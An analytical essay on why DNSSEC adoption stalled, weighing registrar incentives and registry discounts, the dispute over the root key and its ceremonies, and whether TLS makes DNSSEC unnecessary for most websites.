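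If the share of Cloudflare's .com customers using DNSSEC then rose to 15% or 20% within a few years, without a similar rise under top-level domains that lack automation, difficulty would have been holding back many owners. If the share levelled off near 4%, most of these owners never wanted DNSSEC enough to change a setting.

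## The case that registrars paid the cost and others got the benefit

Most domain owners would never need to touch a DNSSEC setting if the registrar running their DNS signed their domains for them. The economic explanation for the stall is that registrars don't do this because they would bear the cost while others got the benefit.

A registrar that signs its customers' domains has to set up the software, train its support staff and keep the signatures current. If it makes a mistake, some visitors can't reach the customers' sites, and the customers call the registrar. Nobody notices when signing works, and it mainly protects visitors, who have no dealings with the registrar and no way to reward it. Similarly, an internet provider that checks signatures gets the complaints when someone else's domain breaks.

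Economists call it a misaligned incentive when one party pays for a measure and others benefit. APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018) uses this idea to explain uneven DNSSEC adoption in the Netherlands, where most public-sector domains were signed, banks had almost completely ignored the standard, and one in five access providers supported it.

ENISA's *Costs of DNSSEC Deployment*, which summarises a 2009 study for the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the costs of deployment as "not well defined" and warns that this uncertainty could itself put organisations off. Some registrars may also have feared losing income. In *DNSSEC deployment incentives*, a post to a DNS-OARC mailing list for DNS engineers, one engineer argued, without giving figures, that registrars sell names at roughly cost and make their money on website certificates, which a technology built on DNSSEC threatened to replace.

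### Ozment and Schechter's model

Signing a domain has little benefit while few resolvers check signatures, and resolvers have little reason to check while few domains are signed. Ozment and Schechter model this problem in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006). In their model, each potential adopter has a fixed cost and a benefit that can only grow as others join. Nobody loses anything by waiting, so each holds off until the benefit exceeds the cost.

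In the simplest version, everyone gets the same benefit, B, which depends only on the share of people who have already adopted, x:

B(x) = ln(1 + (e^M − 1) × x)

Here M is the benefit each person gets once everyone has adopted. The curve rises quickly at first and then flattens, because later adopters add less than early ones. Adoption sustains itself once B(x) is greater than c, which happens when x passes

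(e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1)

For illustration, if M is 3 and c is 1, this tipping point is 9%. Doubling the cost, c, to 2 raises the tipping point to 33%. Below the tipping point nobody adopts, although everyone would be better off if they all did. A subsidy helps by lowering c, and a mandate by adding a penalty for staying out.

The full model lets costs and benefits differ between people, so it can include "losers", who are worse off for adopting even though their adoption helps others by more than it costs. The people who gain could in principle pay the losers, but Ozment and Schechter doubted that this would happen often, because the gains are usually spread over many users.

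Ozment and Schechter did not treat registrars as losers, although registrars fit the description well. They expected registrars to add DNSSEC when customers asked for it. Domain owners can switch registrars cheaply, so a single registrar offering DNSSEC would make it available to everyone. They therefore concentrated on domain owners and internet users, and predicted that subsidised software, a partial mandate and bundling with other security tools would together bring widespread adoption among those who stood to benefit. They were unsure only how long it would take.

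The network effect now looks weaker than the model implies. *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security*, from SIDN, the .nl registry, gives Sweden's validation rate as 88% in December 2022. A Swedish owner who signed a domain could expect to protect most Swedish visitors, so the problem of moving first had largely disappeared. Even so, a large minority of .se domains were still unsigned.

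In the Netherlands, registrars signed about half of all .nl domains while the country's two largest internet providers, KPN and VodafoneZiggo, were not checking signatures. KPN started in 2020, but VodafoneZiggo still had not at the end of 2022. Dutch registrars evidently had some reason to sign that did not depend on local resolvers checking the signatures.

### Trying to buy DNSSEC from 20 registrars

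For their 2017 registrar study, Chung and colleagues tested support for DNSSEC by buying domains as ordinary customers. They started with the 31 companies that ran DNS for the most domains under .com, .net and .org, which together covered 54.3% of all domains there. They excluded nine that only held parked domains and two, Cloudflare and DNSPod, that were not registrars. They bought a .com domain from each of the other 20 and tried to turn on DNSSEC, emailing the company if they could find no option for it.

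They then moved each domain, correctly signed, to their own server and asked the registrar to pass on the DS record. If the registrar accepted it, they also submitted a DS record that did not match the domain's key, to see whether anyone would notice.

| Result | Registrars (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Offered DNSSEC on its own servers | 3 |
| Turned it on by default | 1 (some plans only) |
| Accepted a DS record for an outside server | 11 |
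| Rejected a DS record that didn't match the key | 2 |
| Offered no way to get DNSSEC | 9 |

Three of the 11 registrars accepted DS records only by email, and two of those did not verify the sender, so an attacker could have forged a request and taken over a domain's signatures. At another registrar, a support agent on web chat installed the researchers' DS record on a different customer's domain.

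The economic argument predicts poor service on this scale, since a registrar lost almost nothing by neglecting DNSSEC. The poor service could also mean that registrars found DNSSEC hard to support. One registrar outside this group of 20 told the researchers that it refused DS records for outside servers because owners might paste in the wrong one and take their sites offline.

Adoption varied widely among the three companies that offered DNSSEC on their own servers. OVH, a French company, provided it free to any customer who asked, and 25.9% of its domains were fully signed at the end of 2016. GoDaddy charged $35 a year, and 0.02% of its domains were fully signed. NameCheap included DNSSEC only in some of its more expensive plans, and its figure was 0.59%.

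At the list price, GoDaddy could have earned at most about $274,000 a year from its 7,841 fully signed domains. It ran DNS for 37.7 million domains, so it could have dropped the charge and lost almost no revenue. Price alone can't explain the gap between OVH and GoDaddy, because their customers differ, but a thousandfold difference is hard to explain without price.

OVH's result also bears on whether DNSSEC is too hard to set up. Cloudflare also offered DNSSEC free, but left customers to pass on the DS record themselves. Only 1.9% of Cloudflare's domains had keys, even counting unfinished setups. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Cloudflare had launched the service just over a year earlier. Still, a quarter of OVH's domains is far more than one would expect if owners had no interest in DNSSEC.

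When the researchers asked one registrar why it left DNSSEC off by default and why few customers chose it, an administrator gave three reasons. DNSSEC was free but appeared on the order page among paid options. Some customers wrongly believed that signing would cause trouble for visitors whose resolvers didn't check signatures. Lookups could also take longer. The administrator did not mention support costs, the main deterrent according to the economic argument.

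Adoption depended on very few companies. Two DNS operators accounted for 54% of the fully signed domains under .com, .net and .org, whereas the 26 largest operators together covered half of all domains. The researchers repeated their purchases at the ten registrars with the most signed domains and found that nine signed by default.

Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise since, so there is no current list of large registrars that sign by default, though the 2025 scan by Misell and colleagues gives some indication. At the end of 2016, when Google Domains offered signing only to testers, it had 1,945 domains with keys under .com, .net and .org. It later made signing the default and accounted for more than a quarter of the validly signed domains in the scan, while GoDaddy still signed very few.

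### Paying registrars to sign

To correct the incentive, a few national registries charged registrars less for signed domains. SIDN, the .nl registry, took €0.28 a year off its €3.40 fee for each correctly signed domain, a discount of about 8%. The Swedish registry gave a discount of 10 SEK, about $1.10. Both tested every signed domain daily, and a Dutch registrar whose domains failed too often could lose future discounts. At the end of 2016, Chung and colleagues found DNSSEC keys on 51.6% of .nl domains and 46.7% of .se domains, compared with 0.7% of .com domains.

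These are small amounts per domain, but a large registrar collects them on every domain it signs:

1,000,000 domains × 10 SEK = 10 million SEK a year, or about $1.1 million

Probably no Swedish registrar was quite that big, since .se had only 1.4 million domains in total. A registrar with 100,000 domains would have received about $110,000 a year, and one with 500 about $550. Much of the work is in setting up the system, and signing another domain after that takes very little effort. The discount was therefore worth far more to large registrars.

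Slides published by the German internet industry association eco describe an early version of SIDN's discount scheme in the Netherlands, which aimed to get a few large registrars signing in bulk so that others would follow. The discount was then €0.20 a year. When large registrars began to sign, the number of signed .nl domains rose from 9,842 to 289,544 between one count and the next. It later fell by about 64,000, apparently because one large registrar had technical problems.

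Chung and colleagues describe a similar case in Sweden, where the registry said that signing jumped "literally overnight" after it raised its discount from 2.5% to 5%.

The best evidence that money mattered comes from registrars that sold several kinds of domain. KPN, an internet provider that also sells domains, completed DNSSEC for its .nl customers but not its .com or .se customers. Loopia, the Swedish host, completed it only for .se. Both companies published keys and signatures for their other domains but did not submit the DS records.

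The researchers checked whether the two companies were unable to submit a DS record in .com. They bought a .com domain from Loopia and let Loopia run its DNS, and no DS record appeared. When they used an outside server and asked for a DS record, Loopia installed one. They got the same results with KPN. They concluded that both companies could install DS records but did so by default only where a registry paid.

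This comparison holds the company constant, so it is more convincing than comparing .nl with .com. But the difference could also come from how the companies reached each registry. Both sold .com domains through a partner, Ascio, and dealt directly only with their home registry. Loopia took DS records for outside servers by email, which suggests that someone handled those requests by hand. Doing that for one customer is much easier than automatically sending more than 100,000 DS records through another company.

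Other Dutch and Swedish registrars signed domains that earned them no discount:

- TransIP signed about 99% of its domains in .com, .net and .org as well as in .nl.
- PCExtreme went from 0.44% to 98.3% in .com, .net and .org within ten days in March 2015.
- Antagonist had signed 95.4% of its .nl domains and 52.7% of its .com, .net and .org domains. The second figure was rising as domains came up for renewal and moved to a partner that supported DNSSEC.
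- Binero had signed 92.9% of its .se domains and 37.8% of the others.

In SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, Marco Davids of SIDN Labs, the registry's research team, says that signing in .com and .eu rose when TransIP turned on DNSSEC to get the .nl discount. If he is right, the discount covered TransIP's setup cost, and signing its other domains then cost little. The registrar's cost would then be mostly a one-off, which a temporary payment could cover.

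### What else the paying registries did

The registries that chose to offer discounts were already working hard to promote DNSSEC. SIDN and its Swedish and Czech counterparts helped develop the standard and supported free software for it. The Dutch government required public bodies to use DNSSEC or explain why they didn't, and PowerDNS, a widely used DNS program, added support for it. SIDN also published guidance in Dutch and worked closely with registrars on technical problems. Any of these could have raised signing without a discount, so we can't tell from the gap between .nl and .com how much the discount contributed.

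When Norway's registry, Norid, introduced DNSSEC in December 2014, it offered registrars a free two-day course and updated the software it gave them. It also changed its contract to make clear that registrars could sign customers' domains without asking first. For two years it took 10% off the fee for domains that stayed signed. By November 2015, Norid counted 55% of .no domains as signed, but Norid introduced the measures together, so their effects can't be separated.

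Some Czech registrars saw a commercial reason to sign domains. In 2011 Filip, presenting for the Czech registry, reported that three registrars had turned on DNSSEC by default at no extra charge and regarded it as a marketing advantage. By June 2012, 36.5% of .cz domains were signed (Filip 2012). SIDN lists the Czech registry among those that charge less for signed domains, so marketing was probably not the only attraction. Google Domains is a clearer exception, because it signed millions of domains by default even though .com offers registrars no such discount.

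In a presentation, SIDN Labs (2016) called SIDN's discount for signed domains the most successful of its efforts, but also listed the risk that "money might outweigh quality". SIDN later restricted payment to domains signed with modern, secure algorithms, as SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics* explains. In *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, Lewis (2024) agrees that the economics are against DNSSEC, even with registry payments and free software, but suspects that its design also works against adoption.

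Discounts probably caused much of the rise in signing in .nl and .se. Without them, it is hard to explain the sudden jumps when large registrars joined, or the behaviour of KPN and Loopia. It is unclear how much signing the same discounts would produce among registrars that had received no training or technical help.

### Whether signing lasted

If signing imposed a heavy continuing cost, you would expect registrars to stop once the payments ended. Norway is the best test. Norid, the registry, made its last payment of 3 NOK per signed domain in December 2017. Its chief executive, Hilde Thunem, later said the signed share had stayed at about the same level, and SIDN still put it above 50% in 2022. Ten registrars held 98.4% of the signed domains in September 2018, so the steady share mostly reflects a handful of companies leaving a working system switched on.

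The table compares the four registries with .com. The 2016 figures for the country domains come from *Over 50% of .CZ domains now signed with DNSSEC!* (York, 2016) and differ by several points from those of Chung and colleagues.

| Domain | Payment for signing | Signed in 2016 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| .nl | Continues, on new terms | 45% | over 60% (2025) |
| .se | Unclear | 51.3% | over 50% (2022) |
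| .no | Ended in 2017 | 58.2% | over 50% (2022) |
| .cz | Discount reported; current terms unclear | just over 50% | 66.8% (2025) |
| .com | None | 0.5% | 4.3% (2026) |

The Czech figure for 2025 is from the annual report of the registry, CZ.NIC. Accounts conflict on whether Sweden's discount had ended. APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017) says registrars "used to receive" it, while SIDN wrote in 2022 as if it were still running. Denmark's registry, Punktum dk, rewards registrars for the number of domains they sign, and it paid them for the first half of 2025.

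SIDN has gradually turned its DNSSEC discount into a requirement for receiving incentives. From 2022, registrars had to sign a minimum share of their .nl domains to qualify for any of them, including those for email security and active websites. Realtime Register's *SIDN Incentives*, a registrar's guide for its resellers, puts the minimum at 10%.

After more than a decade of incentive payments, just over 60% of .nl domains are signed. SIDN's *Annual Report 2025* describes that share as stable, with further progress slow, and says SIDN will review all its registrar incentives. The 25 largest registrars hold 83% of .nl domains and could sign most of the remaining unsigned ones themselves, so the difficulty of reaching small registrars doesn't explain the shortfall.

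A national registry can afford a discount of this size. At €0.28 each, discounts on the 2.9 million .nl domains with keys at the end of 2016 would have cost SIDN about €820,000 a year. A $0.30 discount on half of the 159.4 million .com names would cost about $24 million a year.

But the payments did little to get the most important domains signed. A CircleID review of ten years of DNSSEC in .se (2015) describes the expectation that all important institutions would sign to protect their users, and adds, "We could not have been more wrong." Only 65 of 217 government agencies had signed, and not all banks had. The discount gave registrars a reason to sign thousands of small customers' sites at once, but persuading a bank to sign its main domain would have earned a registrar only 10 SEK a year.

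## The case that disputes over who holds the keys held DNSSEC back

ICANN had a signed test copy of the root zone online by June 2007, according to slides by Lamb (2008), but the real root stayed unsigned until July 2010. In between, the US government, ICANN and Verisign argued over who should hold the key. While resolvers had no root key to start from, registrars had less reason to sign domains. The argument, and the distrust it left behind, could explain why DNSSEC stalled.

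### What the holder of the root key could do

Someone with the private half of the root key could sign a false list of keys for the root, use one of those keys to sign a false DS record for .com, and continue down the tree to a false address for www.example.com. A resolver would classify the result as secure. The forger would still have to get the false records to the resolver by intercepting its queries or poisoning its cache.

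Verisign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) described whoever controls this key as "the final authority over what information is published in the root zone". It also warned that if the holder lost the key, operators across the internet would have to reconfigure millions of resolvers.

Without DNSSEC, anyone who can intercept a query can forge the answer, whereas DNSSEC limits this ability to the holders of keys at or above the domain. Signing the root therefore reduces the number of possible forgers, but it also makes people ask who they are. In 2007, many people expected the US government to be one of them.

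### From the "master key" story to two rival proposals

The United States already had a special role in managing the root zone. When a registry wanted to change its records there, ICANN checked the request and the US Department of Commerce authorised it. Verisign then edited the zone and distributed it to the root servers.

A different department, Homeland Security, was paying for a technical plan to sign the root. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study how the internet is run, found that consultants had warned the department in August 2006 that ownership of the keys and mistrust of American intentions could become obstacles. A few months later the department sent a draft to a small group of experts, all of them traditional allies of the US on internet governance. Organisations in countries that had been left out had heard about the draft by ICANN's Lisbon meeting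 in March 2007.

The German news site Heise Online then broke the story. Its *U.S. Department of Homeland Security wants master key for root DNS* (2007) reported that the department wanted the key "solidly in the hands of the US government". Douglas Maughan, who managed the work at Homeland Security, denied this in *Owning the keys to the Internet* (Waterman, 2007). He said the draft did not propose any particular holder, though its options came down to a government agency or a contractor. He promised to make clear in the next version that a body outside the US government could do the job. The Internet Governance Project judged that the story rested "largely on perception".

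Bernard Turcotte, head of Canada's registry and the best-known objector, was milder than the headlines suggested. He told Waterman that unilateral action "could generate friction in the operation of the Internet", but also said that the US government had handled its oversight of the root very well. He worried that one government would decide alone, not that it would forge records.

By January 2008 Huston thought the matter had become "intractably wedged". He wrote that signing the root was easy and that ICANN's staff should simply do it, since they already maintained the zone's contents. He scorned proposals to split the key among many countries and organisations, because each would then have a veto.

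Kaminsky's disclosure that summer made the question urgent. ICANN sent the Commerce Department a proposal on 2 September. In the covering letter, Twomey (2008), ICANN's chief executive, wrote that the proposal would change the existing roles and that ICANN would need to consult its community. The department replied a week later that it did not authorise public consultation, according to a message ICANN's Kim Davies sent to a mailing list for DNS engineers (Davies (2009), in *VeriSign becoming Root-DNSSEC key manager!?*). Verisign submitted its own proposal on 22 September.

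On 9 October the department opened a consultation through its telecommunications agency, NTIA. *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (NTIA, 2008) set out six possible arrangements, including close versions of both proposals. Under all six, the department would authorise changes to the root's keys. A blog quoted by CircleID (2008) said the department was asking for comments on its "plans to retain control of the root".

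ICANN and Verisign each argued that it should be the one to sign the root zone. ICANN's *Proposal To Sign the Root Zone Made Public* (2008) argued that whoever checks a change with the registry should also sign the result, so that nobody could alter it in between. Verisign, which generated the zone, argued that sending it elsewhere for signing would add delay and a chance of tampering.

| Task | ICANN's proposal | Verisign's proposal | Arrangement from 2010 |
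|---|---|---|---|
| Checks requests | ICANN | ICANN | ICANN |
| Authorises changes | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce (until 2016) |
| Edits and signs the zone | ICANN | Verisign | Verisign |
| Controls the root key | ICANN | Root server operators jointly | ICANN, with outside key holders |
| Distributes the zone | Verisign | Verisign | Verisign |

Verisign proposed splitting control of the root key. Up to 16 people can each hold a physical key and a PIN for the device that stores the root key, and the device will sign only if a set number of them take part. Verisign wanted holders who were neutral, competent and internationally acceptable, and it nominated the 12 organisations that run the root servers. The same qualities would also matter in deciding who may inspect AI developers.

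The Internet Governance Project liked the technique but objected to the choice of key holders. Ten of the 13 root servers had operators under US law, and the US government had substantial influence over the operators of six. Verisign's plan required only five operators to agree, so those closest to the US government could have used the key on their own.

Many engineers did not much care who won the dispute over the keys. In CircleID's *Proposal for Signing the DNSSEC Root* (2008), one of them described a joint response that supported either of the parties already trusted with the root and asked for signing to start soon.

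### How the settlement works

The outcome was a compromise. In May 2009 Dengate Thrush (2009), who chaired ICANN's board, wrote to NTIA that he understood the department had decided to give Verisign the zone key, which signs everything except the list of keys. He asked for ICANN to manage the root key, accepted the arrangement as an interim one, and hoped the root would be signed that year. The root was not signed until July 2010, and the interim division of work is still in place.

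ICANN uses the root key only at ceremonies, which its IANA department "usually" holds four times a year (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*). A typical one goes like this:

1. **Storage.** The private key stays inside tamper-resistant devices that can sign with it but won't release it. ICANN keeps them in safes at two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.
2. **Attendance.** Each site has seven volunteer "crypto officers" from outside ICANN and Verisign. At least three of the seven must attend to unlock the device, along with ICANN staff who control the room and the safes.
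3. **Signing.** Verisign supplies the public halves of the zone keys for the coming quarter. The device signs the lists of keys that contain them.
4. **Publication.** ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the script, the logs and the recordings. Verisign then uses the approved zone keys to sign the root zone itself.

The officers come from the international DNS community. The first group, chosen in 2010, included people from Sweden, Brazil, Benin and Russia. Seven other volunteers hold the means to restore a backup, which would require five of them.

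This protection covers less than people often assume. The officers approve the keys for the next three months but never see the records that Verisign signs with them. Verisign acknowledged in 2008 that a thief with the zone key could forge root data. It argued that people worried about control should still concentrate on the root key, because the zone key is short-lived and gets its authority from the root key. That is a fair reason to guard the root key more heavily, but Verisign could still sign a false record without any officer's consent while a zone key is valid.

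The settlement also reduced reliance on the United States less than the list of officers suggests. The officers can refuse to take part, and they would probably notice an unexpected request. But ICANN, Verisign and both sites are in the United States, so American courts have jurisdiction over all of them. In 2016 the Commerce Department gave up its role in authorising changes.

### Replacing the root key

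A resolver that can update itself starts to trust a new root key after the key has been in the root zone, signed by the old key, for 30 days. On other resolvers, someone has to install the new key, and nobody has a complete list of those resolvers.

That uncertainty delayed the first replacement of the root key. Some resolvers report which root keys they trust, and in the months before the change planned for October 2017, these reports suggested that some resolvers trusted only the old key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that the reports were unreliable: some named keys that the root had never used, and resolvers sharing an address could contradict each other. Verisign and ICANN used the extra year to investigate and to contact software developers who had left the new key out of their code. The change in October 2018 caused only a few disruptions,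 which better preparation could have prevented.

ICANN had meant to replace the key every three years, but the second change took eight. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies in 2021. ICANN generated a new key in 2023, then had to retire it because the maker of the storage devices was ending support for them. It generated another in April 2024 on devices from a different maker and published it in the root zone in January 2025. About 500 days later, more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had the new key.

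The root switched to that key at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. ICANN said on 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems (relayed by Japan's registry, JPRS, in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). A German newsletter found no major outages in the first days (Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*). It did find one administrator whose mail had stopped because servers running older versions of Ubuntu Linux could no longer look up signed domains, and an Asus router owner whose firmware had only the old key.

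ICANN plans to revoke the old root key on 11 January 2027 and generate the next one, which will use a different signing algorithm, that April. Neither step would move the root key to a different holder.

### The objection that outlived the settlement

Even if the root key is perfectly guarded, a site owner still depends on the registry that runs the top-level domain. An owner with a .ly address has to trust Libya's registry and whatever government can give that registry orders. The owner can't switch registries without giving up the name.

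Many companies issue TLS certificates, and a browser maker can stop trusting a company that misbehaves. When intruders used the Dutch company DigiNotar to issue false certificates in 2011, browser makers stopped accepting its certificates, and its customers could buy new ones elsewhere. A DNSSEC resolver can't stop trusting the keys for .ly or .com without losing the protection for every domain under it.

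The usual reply is that these bodies already control the names. ICANN (2008) argued in a July paper that signing the root requires no change in who controls it, because DNSSEC only adds a way to check the same data. A registry can likewise already hijack a domain by pointing it at different servers, whether or not the domain is signed. It can then get a TLS certificate for the domain, because issuers give ordinary certificates to anyone who can show control of the name.

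I find this reply convincing for the use DNSSEC has now, which is checking addresses.

It is weaker when applied to proposals to let domain owners publish their TLS keys in signed DNS records, so that browsers would not need certificate companies. Browsers now expect certificate companies to record certificates in public logs, where an owner can spot a false one. DNSSEC has no such log, so a registry could sign a false record and send it to a single victim.

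### Testing the explanation on timing

The usable specification was published in 2005 and the root was signed in 2010, so the dispute can account for at most five years of delay. Three years is more likely, because ICANN's test copy of the signed root was not ready until mid-2007, and testing would have taken some of the remaining time anyway.

Many registries were waiting for the root to be signed, so the delay mattered to them. Until then, resolver operators had to collect and maintain a separate key for each early adopter. NTIA's consultation described these adopters as "islands of trust".

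But registries had another reason to wait. A signed zone must be able to prove that a name doesn't exist, and the original method did this by revealing the existing names just before and after it. With enough queries, an outsider could list every domain in the zone. Huston wrote in January 2008 that this revealed too much for many companies in the domain business, and that engineers had not yet finished the replacement. Some registries would probably have held back even with a key already in place at the root.

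After 2010 most registries signed their zones, some because ICANN required it, but few domain owners and registrars followed. More than two years before the root was signed, Huston had predicted that signing it would still leave universal adoption unlikely, because those who paid for DNSSEC would not be the ones who benefited.

Lasting distrust of the root key is a poor explanation for the later stall. The same key sits above .cz, where two-thirds of domains are signed, and .com, where about 4% are. If people were avoiding DNSSEC because the key is in the United States, you would expect .cz to have the lower share. Registrars' own domains show a similar regional pattern. CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It* reports a study of 698 registrar domains. Only 9.46% had DNSSEC, and European registrars led in adoption even after allowing for size.

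Resolver operators outside the United States don't seem to be avoiding the key either. ICANN put Africa's validation rate at 53% and Ghana's near 98% shortly before the 2026 key change (CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover*).

Distrust could still explain some individual refusals. About a third of country-code domains were unsigned in February 2025, and a government that objected to an American root key might well tell its registry not to sign. But the counts don't distinguish such a registry from a small one without the staff to run DNSSEC. Distrust gives a domain owner little reason to leave a domain unsigned, because that lets anyone on the network path forge its records, in addition to the people the owner distrusts.

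## The case that most websites did not need DNSSEC

The explanations based on difficulty, cost and distrust all assume that website owners would gain something worthwhile by signing. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, has argued since 2007 that most of them wouldn't, because TLS already protects their visitors. Evron (2007), in *A Case Against DNSSEC (A Matasano Miniseries)*, forwarded the first of his essays to a mailing list for DNS engineers. Ptacek granted that anyone could forge a DNS answer, which might send him to the wrong server when he tried to reach his bank. He concluded that DNSSEC "solves a non-problem" because the forger still couldn't make his browser accept that server as the bank's.

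Geoff Huston reached a similar view in his 2024 essay for APNIC. Gutmann (2025) links the two in *Against against DNS* and summarizes their complaint as most people caring about the cost but not the problem.

### Why a forged address is not enough

When someone opens a site over HTTPS, TLS works roughly like this:

1. The browser connects to whatever address DNS supplied.
2. The server sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority that the browser trusts vouches that a particular public key belongs to www.example.com.
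3. The server proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The browser checks both and encrypts the rest of the session.

An impostor can copy the real site's certificate, which is public, but doesn't have the private key and so fails at step 3. The visitor gets a warning instead of the page.

Ptacek later wrote in *Against DNSSEC* (2015), "With TLS properly configured, DNSSEC adds nothing." He argued that sites without TLS would still need it, because DNSSEC would make some attacks on them harder but not impossible. One reason, which the security engineer Eric Rescorla gives in Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part II*, is that an attacker who can alter a user's DNS answers can probably alter the web traffic too, even if the address is correct.

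In *Questions and Answers from "Against DNSSEC"*, Ptacek's alternative to DNSSEC is "Do nothing." Other basic parts of the internet, including traffic routing, are also insecure. Security has to begin at some layer, and he would start above DNS.

Huston agrees that TLS gives the more useful assurance, but he explains its success mainly by who pays and who benefits. A site that sets up TLS gets encrypted sessions, and its visitors can tell they have reached the right site. DNSSEC's costs and benefits fall on different parties. The browser also usually can't tell whether anyone checked the DNSSEC signatures, so it has to authenticate the server anyway.

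| | TLS | DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|
| What a successful check proves | The server holds a key certified for the name | The record came from whoever controls the zone's key |
| Who usually checks | The browser | The resolver |
| Who must take part | The site, one certificate authority and the browser | The DNS operator, the registry, usually a registrar, and the resolver |
| What a user sees if a check fails | A security warning | An error that looks like an outage |
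| Encrypts traffic | Yes | No |
| Use in 2024 | Over 97% of web requests | About 1% of lookups |

The "outage" in the table comes from an old design decision. APNIC's *To DNSSEC or not?* (2023) explains that resolvers report a failed signature with an existing code for a server fault, to stay compatible with older software. A site owner who deploys DNSSEC therefore gets a confusing error when it fails, with no visible sign the rest of the time that it is working.

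### What the largest sites chose

The companies with the most to lose from impostors have mostly left their main domains unsigned. SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled* lists 15 unsigned domains as of autumn 2024, including google.com, amazon.com, microsoft.com, facebook.com, wikipedia.org and chatgpt.com. In 2023 Huston found that the websites of Bank of America, HSBC and BNP Paribas were also unsigned.

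The companies haven't explained why. Randy Bush, a network engineer, guessed in a mailing-list discussion that they see DNSSEC as fragile, haven't seen a costly attack on DNS, and lose thousands of dollars for every minute of a DNS outage (Bush (2022), in *DNSSEC adoption*). SIDN, which wants these companies to sign their domains, gives a similar explanation.

SIDN also mentions that Google and Microsoft have created signed names for mail servers, under smtp.goog and mx.microsoft. So both companies are able to run DNSSEC and willing to rely on the root key. They signed names used for email, where TLS on its own protects less, and left their websites unsigned. This supports Ptacek's argument better than the unsigned websites alone do. It doesn't show that signing google.com would be worthless, since an outage there would also do far more damage.

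Lack of need can't explain the differences between countries. TLS protects Dutch and American websites alike, yet signing is far more common in .nl than in .com. But if signing brings an owner only a small benefit, a small payment to the registrar could easily determine whether the domain gets signed, as the Dutch discount seems to have done.

The explanation also fits recent years better than early ones. Huston writes that secure web pages were once "an expensive luxury service". Many sites had no TLS until certificates became free and browsers pushed them towards HTTPS. In 2007 Ptacek could say that his bank didn't need DNSSEC, but for an ordinary site he could argue only that DNSSEC alone would not have protected it.

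### Certificates that rest on DNS

The weak point is step 2. Before an authority issues a certificate for www.example.com, it must confirm that the applicant controls the domain. It typically asks the applicant to put a file on the website, answer an email sent to the domain or add a DNS record. The authority uses DNS for all these checks, and it can't rely on HTTPS to protect them because the site may not have a certificate yet. If a forged DNS answer deceives the authority, an impostor gets a certificate that browsers accept, and visitors see no warning.

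*Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) reports that researchers fooled five leading certificate authorities into issuing certificates for a target domain, in one case within 35 seconds. The researchers diverted traffic rather than forging DNS answers, so signing the domain would not have been enough to stop them.

Neither Ptacek nor Huston thinks the certificate system is sound. Huston objects that any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any domain, and that browsers have no reliable way to learn that a certificate has been withdrawn. In his 2023 slides, *To DNSSEC or Not to DNSSEC*, he writes "TLS is doing a Fine Job!" and then asks whether it really is. Ptacek wanted the authorities replaced, and expected browsers to catch false certificates by remembering each site's key. Browser makers instead dropped this technique, known as key pinning, because a site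 that made a mistake could lock out its own visitors. Much of the detection now relies on public logs of certificates.

Ptacek blamed problems with the checks on the use of email rather than DNS, and browser makers may be starting to agree. At a meeting recorded by the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, a Google representative said Chrome was considering ending checks by email and telephone by March 2028. Some authorities repeat their checks from several points on the internet, which makes a local forgery easier to catch.

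But since 15 March 2026, the forum has also required certificate authorities to check DNSSEC signatures when they look up evidence that an applicant controls a domain (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025)). They must also check the signatures on the domain's CAA record, in which the owner names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. No authority voted against the rule, and Apple and Mozilla voted for it. The rule applies only to domains that already use DNSSEC, as Henry Birge-Lee, who worked on the ballot, clarified when a member called its original title misleading (CA/Browser Forum's *Discussion Period Begins* (2025)).

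This gives website owners a better reason to sign. It also eases the problem of moving first, because an owner who signs now gets the protection at every authority that follows the rule, even if no visitor's resolver checks signatures.

Rescorla describes a gap in the protection in Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part III*. An attacker who can intercept the authority's connection to the website can still pass a check that relies on a file there. To prevent this, the owner also has to publish a record that restricts authorities to proof supplied through DNS. A standard for this already existed, but authorities were slow to support it. Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA extensions to become mandatory* reports that in February 2026 Chrome began requiring support from authorities that issue certificates automatically, and that the forum voted on the matter in May.

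The rule also makes DNSSEC mistakes more harmful. Realtime Register warned its customers that DigiCert, a large certificate authority, would refuse certificates to domains with DNSSEC errors from 3 March 2026, and that DigiCert was already seeing such errors. The owner of a domain with a faulty signature may now be unable to replace an expiring certificate, which would affect all the site's visitors, not only those whose resolvers check signatures. An owner who was already nervous about DNSSEC could reasonably see this as another reason to avoid it.

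### DANE came too late for the web

DANE (DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities), which the IETF published in August 2012, is a proposal to put TLS keys in signed DNS records so that websites could do without certificate authorities. A browser would fetch the record, check its signatures and compare the key with the one the server presents. A site owner could also keep using ordinary certificates and use the record to tell browsers which ones to accept.

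DANE would have given DNSSEC a visible use on the web. Ptacek thought DNSSEC's real purpose was to replace the certificate authorities, and he opposed it because governments have power over the domain registries.

Browser makers had practical objections to DANE, which Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, set out in ImperialViolet's *Why not DANE in browsers* (2015). To block false certificates with DANE, a browser has to refuse a connection whenever it can't fetch the DANE record. Otherwise an attacker could get around the check by blocking the lookup. In an earlier Chrome experiment, 4–5% of users couldn't fetch a somewhat unusual type of DNS record even though their connections worked. DANE's records are larger and more unusual, and every extra lookup would slow the page down.

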